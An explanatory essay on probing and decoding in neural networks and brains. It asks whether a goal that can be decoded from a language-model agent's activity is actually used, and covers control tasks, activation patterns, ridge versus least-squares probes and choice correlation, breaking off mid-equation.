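# When a goal can be decoded from a network, does the network use it?

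## What a decoder shows and what a read-out is

Probing, which neuroscientists call decoding, tests what information the internal activity of a neural network or a brain contains. A researcher records the activity many times while some variable changes, such as the tilt of a line on a screen or the place an agent has to reach. The researcher then trains a small statistical model, called a probe or decoder, to predict the variable from the recordings alone. If it also predicts well on recordings it was not trained on, the activity contains information about the variable. A probe cannot show whether the network or the brain uses that information.

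In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe to find an agent's goal. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which had to move one step at a time across a grid, drawn as text, to reach a goal square. The researchers recorded activity at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason about its move, and trained the probe to tell which squares held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probe identified the true goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size. It tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal too, but even on the largest grids, which were 15 by 15 squares, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal.

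Someone with the recordings and the probe could work out roughly where the goal is. This is expected, since the prompt contains the whole grid, including the goal. It is harder to tell whether the model's next step depends on the activity that the probe picked up. Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, replacing activity from one run with activity from another in which the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the probed positions was ineffective, and they leave the causal question open.

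### Probe, read-out and use

A site is a place in a network where a researcher probes or changes activity, for instance one layer at one position in the text. The activity levels of the N units at a site, r₁ to r_N, form the activity vector r. A probe is a mapping, chosen by the researcher, from r to a guess about the goal. The read-out is the mapping from r to behaviour that the system's own later stages carry out. Training or evolution has fixed the read-out, and the researcher has to work it out by experiment, even in an artificial network whose weights are all known.

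A system uses a representation of the goal if changing the encoded goal changes behaviour the way a real change of goal would. If an intervention merely disrupts behaviour, for example by making the agent wander aimlessly, we learn only that the altered part of the network matters for something.

A linear model makes these definitions precise. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, set it out for monkeys judging the direction in which they are moving, and it carries over to goals with a change of letters. Let g be the goal's position along one axis of the grid, say its column. The mean activity f(g) is the average of r over all inputs with the goal at g. The signal direction f′ is the direction in which this mean moves when the goal moves a little. The noise covariance Σ describes how the units vary,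 singly and together, while the goal stays put. With activity and goal both measured from a reference point, so that constants drop out, the system behaves as if the goal were at

ĝ = wᵀr = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

where w holds the read-out weights. This ĝ is the behavioural estimate. For an agent on a grid it is the column that its steps are heading for.

If the goal moves by a small amount δ, mean activity moves by δf′ and the behavioural estimate by δwᵀf′. An agent that is right on average therefore needs wᵀf′ = 1. Its errors around that average have variance wᵀΣw. The weights that make this variance smallest are

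w = Σ⁻¹f′ / (f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′)

and a linear probe with plenty of training data ends up with weights proportional to these, because its training minimises error. Nothing forces the system's own weights to match. The condition wᵀf′ = 1 is one equation in N unknowns, so at a site with a thousand units there are 999 dimensions along which the weights can vary while the agent stays right on average.

In an artificial network, "noise" here means variation in activity that comes from the input, since running the network twice on the same input usually produces the same activity. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes variation that comes in with the stimulus from noise inside the animal. It calls the sources of the stimulus variation nuisance variables, which are properties of the input that alter the activity but are irrelevant to the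 task, such as lighting when someone judges the colour of a surface. On a grid, the layout of distant walls can be a nuisance variable. Σ describes how the activity at the site varies when the goal is fixed and everything else changes.

A probe can put a large weight on a unit that carries no information about the goal by itself, even if the system ignores that unit. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes such a case for brain scans, and an example with two units illustrates it. Suppose that unit 1 rises by one for every column the goal moves and unit 2 does not respond to the goal, so that f′ = (1, 0). Both have a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlates at 0.8. The best weights are then (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of unit 2 cancels part of the noise in unit 1 and cuts the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.36. The system may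 instead read unit 1 alone, with weights (1, 0), and still be correct on average.

The same algebra covers several sites that feed the output in parallel. With two sites A and B, the condition for being right on average becomes a_A + a_B = 1, where a_A = w_Aᵀf′_A is the share of the behavioural estimate that comes through site A. If the activity at A is shifted as though the goal had moved by δ, and B is left unchanged, behaviour shifts by a_A·δ. The decoding accuracy at A does not determine a_A, because the accuracy depends only on f′ and Σ while a_A also depends on w, so a goal can be perfectly decodable at a site whose share is zero.

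### How decodable information goes unused

Later stages of a network may not use the decoded information at all. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small language-model-style networks on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could decode how many brackets were open at any point. Removing the direction that carried this count did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the network, since closing a bracket correctly only requires knowing which one opened last. But cutting the single attention link (the channel through which one position in the text takes in information from another) between a closing bracket and its partner lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link.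 Further interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the decodable directions do help compute where the crucial link points, so the network probably used the information in an intermediate step even though its final prediction did not draw on it directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information a probe had identified and found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the task depends on that information.

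The system may instead rely on a copy held elsewhere. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts the objects in an image. In its final layers, a probe could decode the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the patches that contained objects, but transplanting those patches from an image with a different count did not change the answer. Transplanting a separate summary token, from which the network takes its answer, did change it. In the middle layers, the object patches carried only a weak trace of the count, but transplanting one of them could change the answer from 1 to 2, so a poor probe result does not prove that the network makes no use of a site.

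Sometimes a network contains information in a format that its later stages cannot use. The retina passes on all the information that vision uses to tell a cat from a dog, but no single neuron could pick out the cats by adding up the retina's signals. Yang and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units each take the value +1 or −1, and the variable of interest depends only on whether they agree. Neither unit alone is informative, and no weighted sum of the two helps, but their product always gives the answer. The grid agent may be a similar case. On 11 by 11 grids, the nonlinear probe labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear one managed 39.1 per cent. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could still use the map, but a simple weighted sum is a poor guess at how they would read it.

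Depth in the network can have a similar effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) finds that the expertise of a language model's conversation partner is easiest to decode from the model's activity at layer 8, where changing that activity has no effect on the output. The same change made past the network's midpoint recovers most of the effect, which begins near layer 36. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not generalize.

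Finally, the system may read something that is merely correlated with the probed activity. In the two-unit example, a system that reads only unit 1 gives unit 2 a weight of zero, yet unit 2 still correlates with behaviour at 0.8. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues encountered a similar problem in two areas of the monkey cortex that carry information about heading, the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd). Neurons in VIP predicted the animals' choices considerably better than neurons in MSTd, but only inactivating MSTd made the animals worse at the task. Their analysis shows that the brain could be giving VIP either too little weight or too much, depending on the structure of the noise, so these results don't establish that the brain does not read VIP.

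### Knowing which eye saw it

Which eye a signal came from is the standard example of information that can be decoded from the brain but that people report poorly. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, cells that prefer one eye cluster together in columns. Later areas merge the signals from the two eyes. Grace Lindsay uses this example in The Transmitter's *The visual system's lingering mystery* to explain why decoders alone cannot show how a brain uses what it encodes.

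Baker (2017), in *Decoding eye-of-origin outside of awareness*, compared what a classifier could decode from brain activity with what 24 people could report. The people saw striped patterns in one eye or both while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The classifier distinguished left eye from right with up to 62 per cent accuracy, while the people scored 49 per cent, where guessing gives 50. For the tilt of the stripes, the classifier peaked at 59 per cent and the people scored 95. The classifier's percentages are not strictly comparable with the people's, because it used averages over many trials and they judged one trial at a time. But the classifier had that advantage for tilt too and still did slightly worse on it than on eye of origin, so ranking the two features by decodability would put them in the wrong order for what people can report.

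In an earlier brain-scanning study, *Knowing with Which Eye We See*, Schwarzkopf, Schindler and Rees (2010) decoded the eye of origin from fine patterns of activity in the primary visual cortex, but reliably only for coarse stripes. Participants named the eye somewhat better than chance, and were right 57 per cent of the time for coarse stripes and 66 per cent for fine ones, the reverse of what the decoding would suggest. The researchers suspect that participants relied on the overall level of response in the visual cortex, which differed slightly between the eyes, and not on the patterns the decoder used. This remains a conjecture, since the analysis included only eight participants. Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke ‘unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, also cautions that healthy observers can retrieve some eye-of-origin information from coarse patterns. People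 cannot report the eye accurately, but they seem to have some access to it.

Failing to report a signal is also different from failing to use it. In experiments described in Li (2018), *Ocularity Feature Contrast Attracts Attention Exogenously*, people searched for a tilted bar among many others. They found it faster when it was shown to one eye and all the other bars were shown to the other eye. When a different bar was the only one shown to its eye, they usually looked at that bar first, although nothing they could see set it apart. Information that people don't draw on in verbal reports can apparently still guide their eyes. A signal is always used by some read-out for some behaviour, so anyone claiming that a system "does not use" a signal needs to specify both. The read-out can also change. Lindsay cites a 2008 experiment in which inactivating a visual area impaired monkeys' coarse judgements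 of depth, but not after they had trained on a finer version of the task, even though the area's responses had not observably changed.

### The dispute over decoding and representation

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what decoding shows. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the disputed inference as the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from patterns of activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. They think the dictum is false, but first they make the best case for it that they can. If one brain area represents something for another, the second must be able to decode it. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, which is roughly what a single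 neuron does. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, a neuron could too, and the information is already in a usable form.

They reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that the classifiers use any weighted combination that separates the conditions, whatever its source. In one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from the area that specialises in motion. Failure to decode information doesn't show that an area lacks it, either. Classifiers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of monkeys' anterior face areas, although recordings from single neurons show that those areas encode it strongly.

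Part of this argument depends on brain scanners, which combine the activity of thousands of neurons into each measurement and so create patterns that no neuron receives. That part doesn't apply to artificial networks, where a researcher can record every unit exactly. The rest still applies, because the probe's weights follow from f′ and Σ, and the system may use different weights.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept most of the limits but focus on what decoding can still show. Successful decoding on fresh data shows that the information is present in a format the decoder can use. If the decoder is linear, a downstream neuron with access to enough of the pattern could read the information out in one step. How much we learn about the code depends on the test. Signals from the retina would be enough for a decoder to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. A decoder that also works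 on cats and dogs outside its training data is detecting something closer to the category. They add that a decoder trained to predict behaviour, including errors, runs in the same direction as the brain's own processing, from neural activity to behaviour, and can serve as a rough model of it.

The two camps differ on this last point. Ritchie and colleagues hold that a correlation with behaviour is too weak, because badly formatted information can correlate with whatever the brain does read. They want a psychological model to connect the decoded information to behaviour through a specific prediction, such as faster responses to stimuli that evoke activity far from the boundary between two categories, which some experiments have found. The camps otherwise disagree less than the word "false" suggests. A linear decoder shows what a later stage could read, and neither camp claims that it shows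 what that stage does read.

*What Decoding Can't Do*, by Weiskopf, separates predictive from functional inference. In predictive inference, neural activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, as a biomarker is of a disease. In functional inference, the activity is part of the mechanism that carries out the process. Classifiers are good at predictive inference but are not built to track causes. One study decoded reinforcement from 30 per cent of all the measured points in the brain, and few people would assign that function to all of them. Prediction is enough for an engineer who wants to know where an agent is heading, as long as the correlation lasts. But someone who says the agent goes there because of the decoded goal is making a functional claim.

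### The order of the tests

Showing that a network uses a goal takes more tests than the probe, and they are best run in order. The probe is tested first, on held-out inputs, to establish that the goal can be decoded at the site. Error analysis then holds the goal fixed and checks whether the agent tends to head towards the wrong square when the probe decodes that square. The usual measure is the choice correlation, which is the correlation between a unit's activity and the behaviour when the goal is fixed. A clear link shows that the agent acts on this activity or on something that varies with it. A redundancy check then looks for the same goal, with the same errors, at other sites, because every copy will predict behaviour even if the network uses only one.

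The researcher then compares several candidate read-outs w, such as the probe's own weights, a plain average of the units, or weights that leave the site out, to see which best reproduces what the agent does.

Intervention comes last because a failed intervention is hard to interpret without the other results. When Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the positions they had probed, the agent's behavior did not change. The agent may not have been using the goal information there, or copies in the layers and positions they left unpatched may have been enough to maintain its behavior.

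## Choosing the goal variable, the site and the probe

Before testing a probe, a researcher has to decide which variable it should predict, from which site and on which inputs. The choice of variable can determine whether the probe succeeds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while linear probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99 per cent. The network had a simple code for the board, but it sorted the pieces by player rather than colour. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about what a network represents is testable only if it names the model, the site, the variable and the set of inputs.

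Goals raise the same problem. A probe could predict the goal's grid column, or how many columns the goal is to the left or right of the agent. A network may represent one but not the other.

### Separating the goal from what travels with it

If an agent always starts in the same corner, the goal's position determines its distance, its direction and usually the best first step. A probe for goal location may then pick up any of these. Randomizing the agent's starting position only partly solves this problem. Let x be the agent's column and g the goal's column, drawn independently from the same range. The displacement g − x still has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with g. At a site that holds only the displacement, a linear probe for the goal's column would therefore explain half the variance, which could be mistaken for moderate success.

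More recordings of the same kind do not solve this. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that data analysis cannot tell whether two processes vary together because the brain works that way or because the experimenter's stimuli happened to link them. The researcher has to build test inputs in which the variables come apart. On a grid, four changes do most of the work:

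- Slide the agent, the goal and the walls two columns to the right. The displacement, the distance and the best next step stay the same. A probe for goal location should move its prediction by two columns, while a probe that has learned the displacement will not.
- Leave the goal in place and move the agent to the other side of it. The direction to the goal reverses, and the predicted location should not change.
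- Put a wall beside the agent so that the shortest route begins with a step away from the goal. The next action then disagrees with the direction to the goal, and the walking distance with the straight-line distance.
- Place goals on squares where they rarely appeared in training. A probe that leans on how often each square held the goal will pull its predictions back towards the usual squares.

The agent may also head for the usual square. The researcher then has to choose between two labels, the marked goal and the square that the agent goes to. The labels agree whenever the agent succeeds, so the researcher cannot tell from a high score on successful runs which one the probe decodes. Labels that depend on behaviour also become outdated when the agent changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about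 pushing boxes onto targets, for variables that depend on what the agent does later. The researchers therefore generated new data to train and test the probes at each stage of the agent's training that they examined.

When researchers can't redesign the inputs, they can shuffle labels to estimate how much a confound contributes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed language models' activity during step-by-step reasoning to predict whether the activity at one point, pasted into a run that had to answer at once, would produce the right answer. A point's position in the text might predict this by itself, so one of their controls shuffles the labels only among points at the same position. For a goal probe, researchers can shuffle goal locations among inputs that share the same next action. If the probe scores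 as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it has learned nothing about the goal beyond what the next action reveals.

These tests don't rule out one alternative. If a site separately encodes the agent's column, x, and the displacement to the goal, g − x, a linear probe can add them to get the goal's column, g. The probe will then track the goal through every rearrangement of the grid, even if the network never computes that sum.

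### Baselines and control tasks

When the prompt contains the goal, activity from almost any layer will carry some trace of it. Probing an untrained network gives a rough first estimate of how much decoding accuracy doesn't depend on training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the activity of a trained network that generates candidate drug molecules. On the same 32,054 molecules, probes on the same architecture with random weights scored 0.581. For molecular size and weight, probes did slightly better on the untrained network. The probes had picked up properties of the input and the architecture, and nothing that the network had learned.

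The goal can also be compared with other items in the same input. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues, the prompt specified both the walls and the goal, but the probes recovered the walls only vaguely. So information given in the prompt is not necessarily easy to decode at the end of it. The comparison is slightly biased against the walls, since a grid has many walls and only one goal.

Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could get the tags right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy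 on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

A control task for goals can give each wall layout a random "pseudo-goal" square that stays fixed while the real goal and the agent move around. The test set reuses the layouts with new goal and agent positions. A probe that predicts the pseudo-goals well is memorising layouts, and it could do the same with real goals if some layouts tend to come with goals in certain places. This control is better than giving each goal square a random substitute, which would only rename the outputs of a probe with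 one output per square and leave the control task exactly as easy as the real one.

For coordinates, researchers often shuffle the target values instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, repeats the shuffle ten times and reports the probe error reduction:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

Suppose goals are spread evenly over 11 columns. Always guessing the middle column gives an average error of about 2.7 columns, so a probe with an average error of 1 column has an error reduction of about 0.63. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a similar ratio for physical quantities such as an object's state, with a single shuffled control for all the models it compares.

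Shuffled values and Hewitt and Liang's random tags measure different things. A word keeps its random tag in the test set, so a probe that memorises the tags does well there. After a full shuffle, nothing about a new input predicts its label, so even the most powerful probe cannot beat a constant guess. Shuffling therefore measures chance performance but does not show whether a probe memorises.

Selectivity can mislead because it also depends on what information the network's activity contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads information out of a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it appear the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests had suggested the opposite. They attribute the high score on random tags partly to the model's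 activity, which contains the identity of each word, and that identity determines the random tag. Similarly, activity that contains the wall layout gives a probe most of what it needs to predict the pseudo-goals. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes of the same kind at the same site.

### Comparing sites

Accuracy on its own can also favour the wrong layer. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which the probe uses as a shortcut to the part of speech. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3 per cent, close to the second layer's accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Comparing accuracy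 with the untrained network alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. The two baselines can disagree, so it helps to run both.

Comparing probe accuracy across layers is more informative when the input does not state the goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a six-layer transformer trained on the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals on a grid. Linear probes identified the current subgoal, which the network had to infer, about 30 per cent of the time in the early layers and about 50 per cent from roughly the middle onwards. A rise like this is better evidence that the network computes something about the goal than a high score in the first layer, where the probe may only be recovering information from the input.

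Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering (pushing activity in a chosen direction to change the output) both tend to work best in the middle layers of language models. That is an average over many variables and models. The layer where a variable is easiest to decode can be far from the layer where changing it affects the output, as with the conversation partner's expertise in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. A researcher who keeps only the layer with the best probe may discard the layer that the network uses.

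### Linear or nonlinear

Hewitt and Liang point out that if activity preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. When the prompt contains a goal, a large nonlinear probe may therefore compute the goal itself, and its success shows only that the activity contains the information needed to compute it. Suppose one group of units encodes the distance d to the goal and another encodes its direction θ. The goal's horizontal displacement is d cos θ, which no weighted sum of the two groups' activity can produce in general. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication even if the network never performs it.

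A linear probe's failure is equally ambiguous. The information may be absent, the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable, as with the black and white pieces in Othello, or the network may represent the variable along a curve. Lee and colleagues describe language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that Sunday lies next to Monday. Direction to a goal is also circular, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. A linear probe that fails to predict the angle in degrees may still predict its sine and cosine.

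It makes sense to start with a linear probe and add capacity in small steps. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which control robots. It trains probes of increasing width to predict how much of a task remains, and trains the same probes on shuffled labels. It treats extra capacity as informative only if it improves predictions of the real labels significantly more than predictions of the shuffled ones.

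Small nonlinear probes can be enough. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags fell only from 97.3 to 97.2 per cent, while accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8 to 80.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Hewitt and Liang do not rule out larger probes altogether. On a harder task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity. On Arghal and colleagues' grid agent, the nonlinear probe labelled nearly twice as many squares correctly as the linear one. A control task at each probe size would help to show how much of that gap comes from the probe.

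### Weights and activation patterns

A linear probe can give large weights to units that carry no goal signal, so its weights don't reliably show where the signal lies. In the two-unit example in the previous section, the best weights were (1, −0.8), although only unit 1 responded to the goal. In an example from Haufe and colleagues with two channels of brain activity, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Using both channels this way raises the correlation with the experimental condition to 0.92, from 0.83 for the informative channel alone. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

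The remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly each unit expresses the signal that the probe extracts. Write p for the probe's weights, to keep them apart from the system's own read-out weights w. For a probe with one output,

activation pattern = Σᵣp / var(pᵀr)

where Σᵣ is the covariance of the activity over all inputs, including the variation that the goal causes. For the two-unit example, let V be the variance of the goal's column. Then Σᵣp comes to (0.36 + V, 0) and var(pᵀr) to 0.36 + V, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). This is the signal direction f′, and the misleading weight on unit 2 has gone.

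Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings in which a strong distractor overlapped with a weak signal. The weights of an ordinary classifier correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar gap in two language models, where the cosine similarity between their probes' weights and the corresponding activation patterns was only 0.30 and 0.23 (1 would mean the same direction). The activation patterns had a similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the two classes' average activity, so they built the directions for their interventions from class averages instead of probe weights.

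For a probe trained by ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the target, which a researcher can compute without training a probe. However, any variable that varies with the goal also contributes to the pattern, so a pattern from badly designed inputs may show where the network holds the direction to the goal rather than the goal itself.

### Why an accurate probe can point in an inert direction

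Weights also mislead when researchers use them to intervene, commonly by pushing the activity along the probe's direction to see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the network may not use the goal at that site, or the fitting procedure may have chosen a useless direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how often the fitting procedure can be at fault.

Their argument starts from the principal components of the activity, which are perpendicular directions along which the activity varies independently, in the sense that its coordinates are uncorrelated. Take one such direction. Let z_j be the activity's coordinate along it for input j, and g_j the goal's column, both measured from their averages. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best weight for each direction does not depend on the others. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared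 weights to the squared error, so the quantity to minimise is

Σ_j (p z_j − g_j)² + λp²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p(Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j g_j. Dividing by the number of inputs, n, yields

p = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the goal in the sample, and σ² is the variance along the direction. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0, with p = cov/σ².

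Even a direction unrelated to the goal will typically have a covariance with it of around σσ_g/√n in a finite sample, where σ_g is the standard deviation of the goal's column. The least-squares weight is then around σ_g/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10,000 inputs and σ_g is 3 columns. One direction has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates with the goal at 0.8, so its covariance with the goal and its least-squares weight are both 2.4. Another direction is unrelated to the goal and has a standard deviation of 0.001. Its covariance with the goal, which is due to chance, is about 0.00003, and dividing by its variance of 0.000001 gives a weight of 30. The probe now points mostly along the unrelated direction. Its predictions are only slightly less accurate, because activity in that direction varies little and shifts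 them by only about 0.03 columns. With λ = 100, the weight on the unrelated direction drops to 0.003, while the weight on the useful one drops only to 2.38.

The probe's large weight on the quiet direction becomes a problem when the researcher intervenes. A shift of about 0.03 along that direction is enough to move the probe's decoded goal by one column, but it may have no effect on the network's later stages.

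Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks where they knew what a successful intervention should do. One was a small transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the researchers could calculate exactly how the network's predictions should change when those probabilities change. The other was Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, which completed sentences about when well-known people were born. The researchers replaced the activity along the probe's direction with its value for a person born in another decade and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. Earlier work had already found a direction in this model that influences such answers, so a failure would suggest a problem with the probe rather than the model.

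They compared least squares and ridge regression with distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects a direction by its effect on the output. Probe loss is the squared error in decoding the variable. Intervention loss is the squared difference between the network's output after the intervention and the output it should have produced.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
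|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

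In both networks, the least-squares probe decoded most accurately but was useless for intervening. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the one DAS found. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. The ridge probes decoded less accurately but came close to DAS in their effect on the output.

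Directions that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. The researchers tested this in Llama by running DAS within the 100 directions that the least-squares probe weighted most heavily, and found no combination that moved the output.

Testing the probe on held-out inputs, the usual safeguard, revealed the problem in only one of the networks. When Emneby and colleagues split the Llama data, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training inputs to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's loss on held-out sequences (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet it was inert. The least-squares formula inflates both chance covariance, which disappears in new data, and weak but genuine correlations, which can persist in new data even if the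 network doesn't use them.

Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for λ and choosing the one with the lowest intervention loss. Probe loss on the fitted data rose steadily with λ, so choosing by decoding accuracy on that data would always favour no penalty. Intervention loss fell and then rose again. For a goal probe, this means using some of the test inputs to pick λ and keeping others for the final intervention, so that the reported result is not just the best of several attempts. Plain least squares is still used, for example for the linear probe in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*. It can show that information is present, but a failed intervention along its direction is weak evidence that the network does not use that information.

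In the ridge formula, the weights become proportional to the covariance alone as λ becomes very large, and this covariance is the activation pattern of a least-squares probe. A stronger penalty turns the probe's direction away from the noise-cancelling weights and towards that pattern. This largely reconciles the advice above with Haufe and colleagues' warning that penalties do not make weights interpretable. In Llama, the best penalty gave a direction partway between the two. That direction had a variance of 3.83 and largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570, so ridge regression does not simply favour the directions with the most activity.

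The mathematics proves that least squares is prone to this failure, but it does not guarantee that ridge regression will find the direction a network uses. Even the best ridge probe in Llama removed only about half of the intervention loss. The experiments cover one language model and one small transformer. The theory applies only to regression on continuous variables, while most probes are classifiers. It covers a probe that predicts the goal's row and column, but not one that classifies squares as goal, agent, wall or floor.

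## Do errors in the decoded goal predict the agent's actions?

On most inputs a good probe decodes the true goal and the agent heads for it, so the agent would behave the same way whether or not it used the activity that the probe reads. Researchers can learn more by checking whether the agent makes the same mistake when the probe gets the goal wrong. Neuroscientists have compared errors decoded from neurons with animals' errors in this way for three decades, and much of their work has gone into finding out what a match means.

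### Choice probability in area MT

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded from single neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the monkey visual cortex that responds to motion. The monkey stared at a spot of light while dots appeared for two seconds in the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to. Some of the dots moved together, either in the neuron's preferred direction (the one that made it fire most) or in the opposite direction, and the others appeared at random places. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction, and got water or juice if it was right. The fraction of dots moving together was often so small that the monkey made mistakes, and on some trials it was zero.

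Even when the stimulus stayed the same, the neuron's firing and the monkey's answer varied from trial to trial. The researchers sorted the trials with a given stimulus by the monkey's answer and compared the neuron's firing in the two groups. Choice probability is the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the other direction. Suppose the neuron fired 12, 15 and 20 times on three trials where the monkey chose the preferred direction, and 10, 14 and 16 times on three where it chose the other. The neuron fired more on the preferred-direction trial in six of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that the firing does not help predict the answer, and a value of 1 means that comparing the firing on two such trials always shows which trial led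 to which answer.

The average choice probability across 299 neurons in four monkeys was about 0.55. Neurons fired about 7 per cent more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the neurons differed significantly from 0.5 when tested individually. A reliable estimate for one neuron required around 100 trials for each answer.

Random dots contain slightly more rightward motion on some trials than on others, which could affect both the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice and so explain the link between them. Britten and colleagues therefore repeated exactly the same dot pattern in some sessions, and choice probability did not noticeably change. It did change when they made the neuron irrelevant to the task. The link disappeared or reversed slightly when the dots were outside the area that the neuron responded to, and it weakened when the dots moved roughly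 at right angles to the neuron's preferred direction. They concluded that MT neurons contribute to the decision, and that the brain must pool many of them, since a decision based on just a few would have followed each neuron's activity much more closely.

### Choice correlation and read-out weights

An agent on a grid can head for any of dozens of squares, so a measure built for two choices is awkward. Choice correlation uses the behavioural estimate ĝ = wᵀr instead. When the goal is fixed, the covariance between unit k and ĝ is the sum of unit k's covariances with all the units, each multiplied by that unit's read-out weight. This is the k-th entry of Σw. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

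C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

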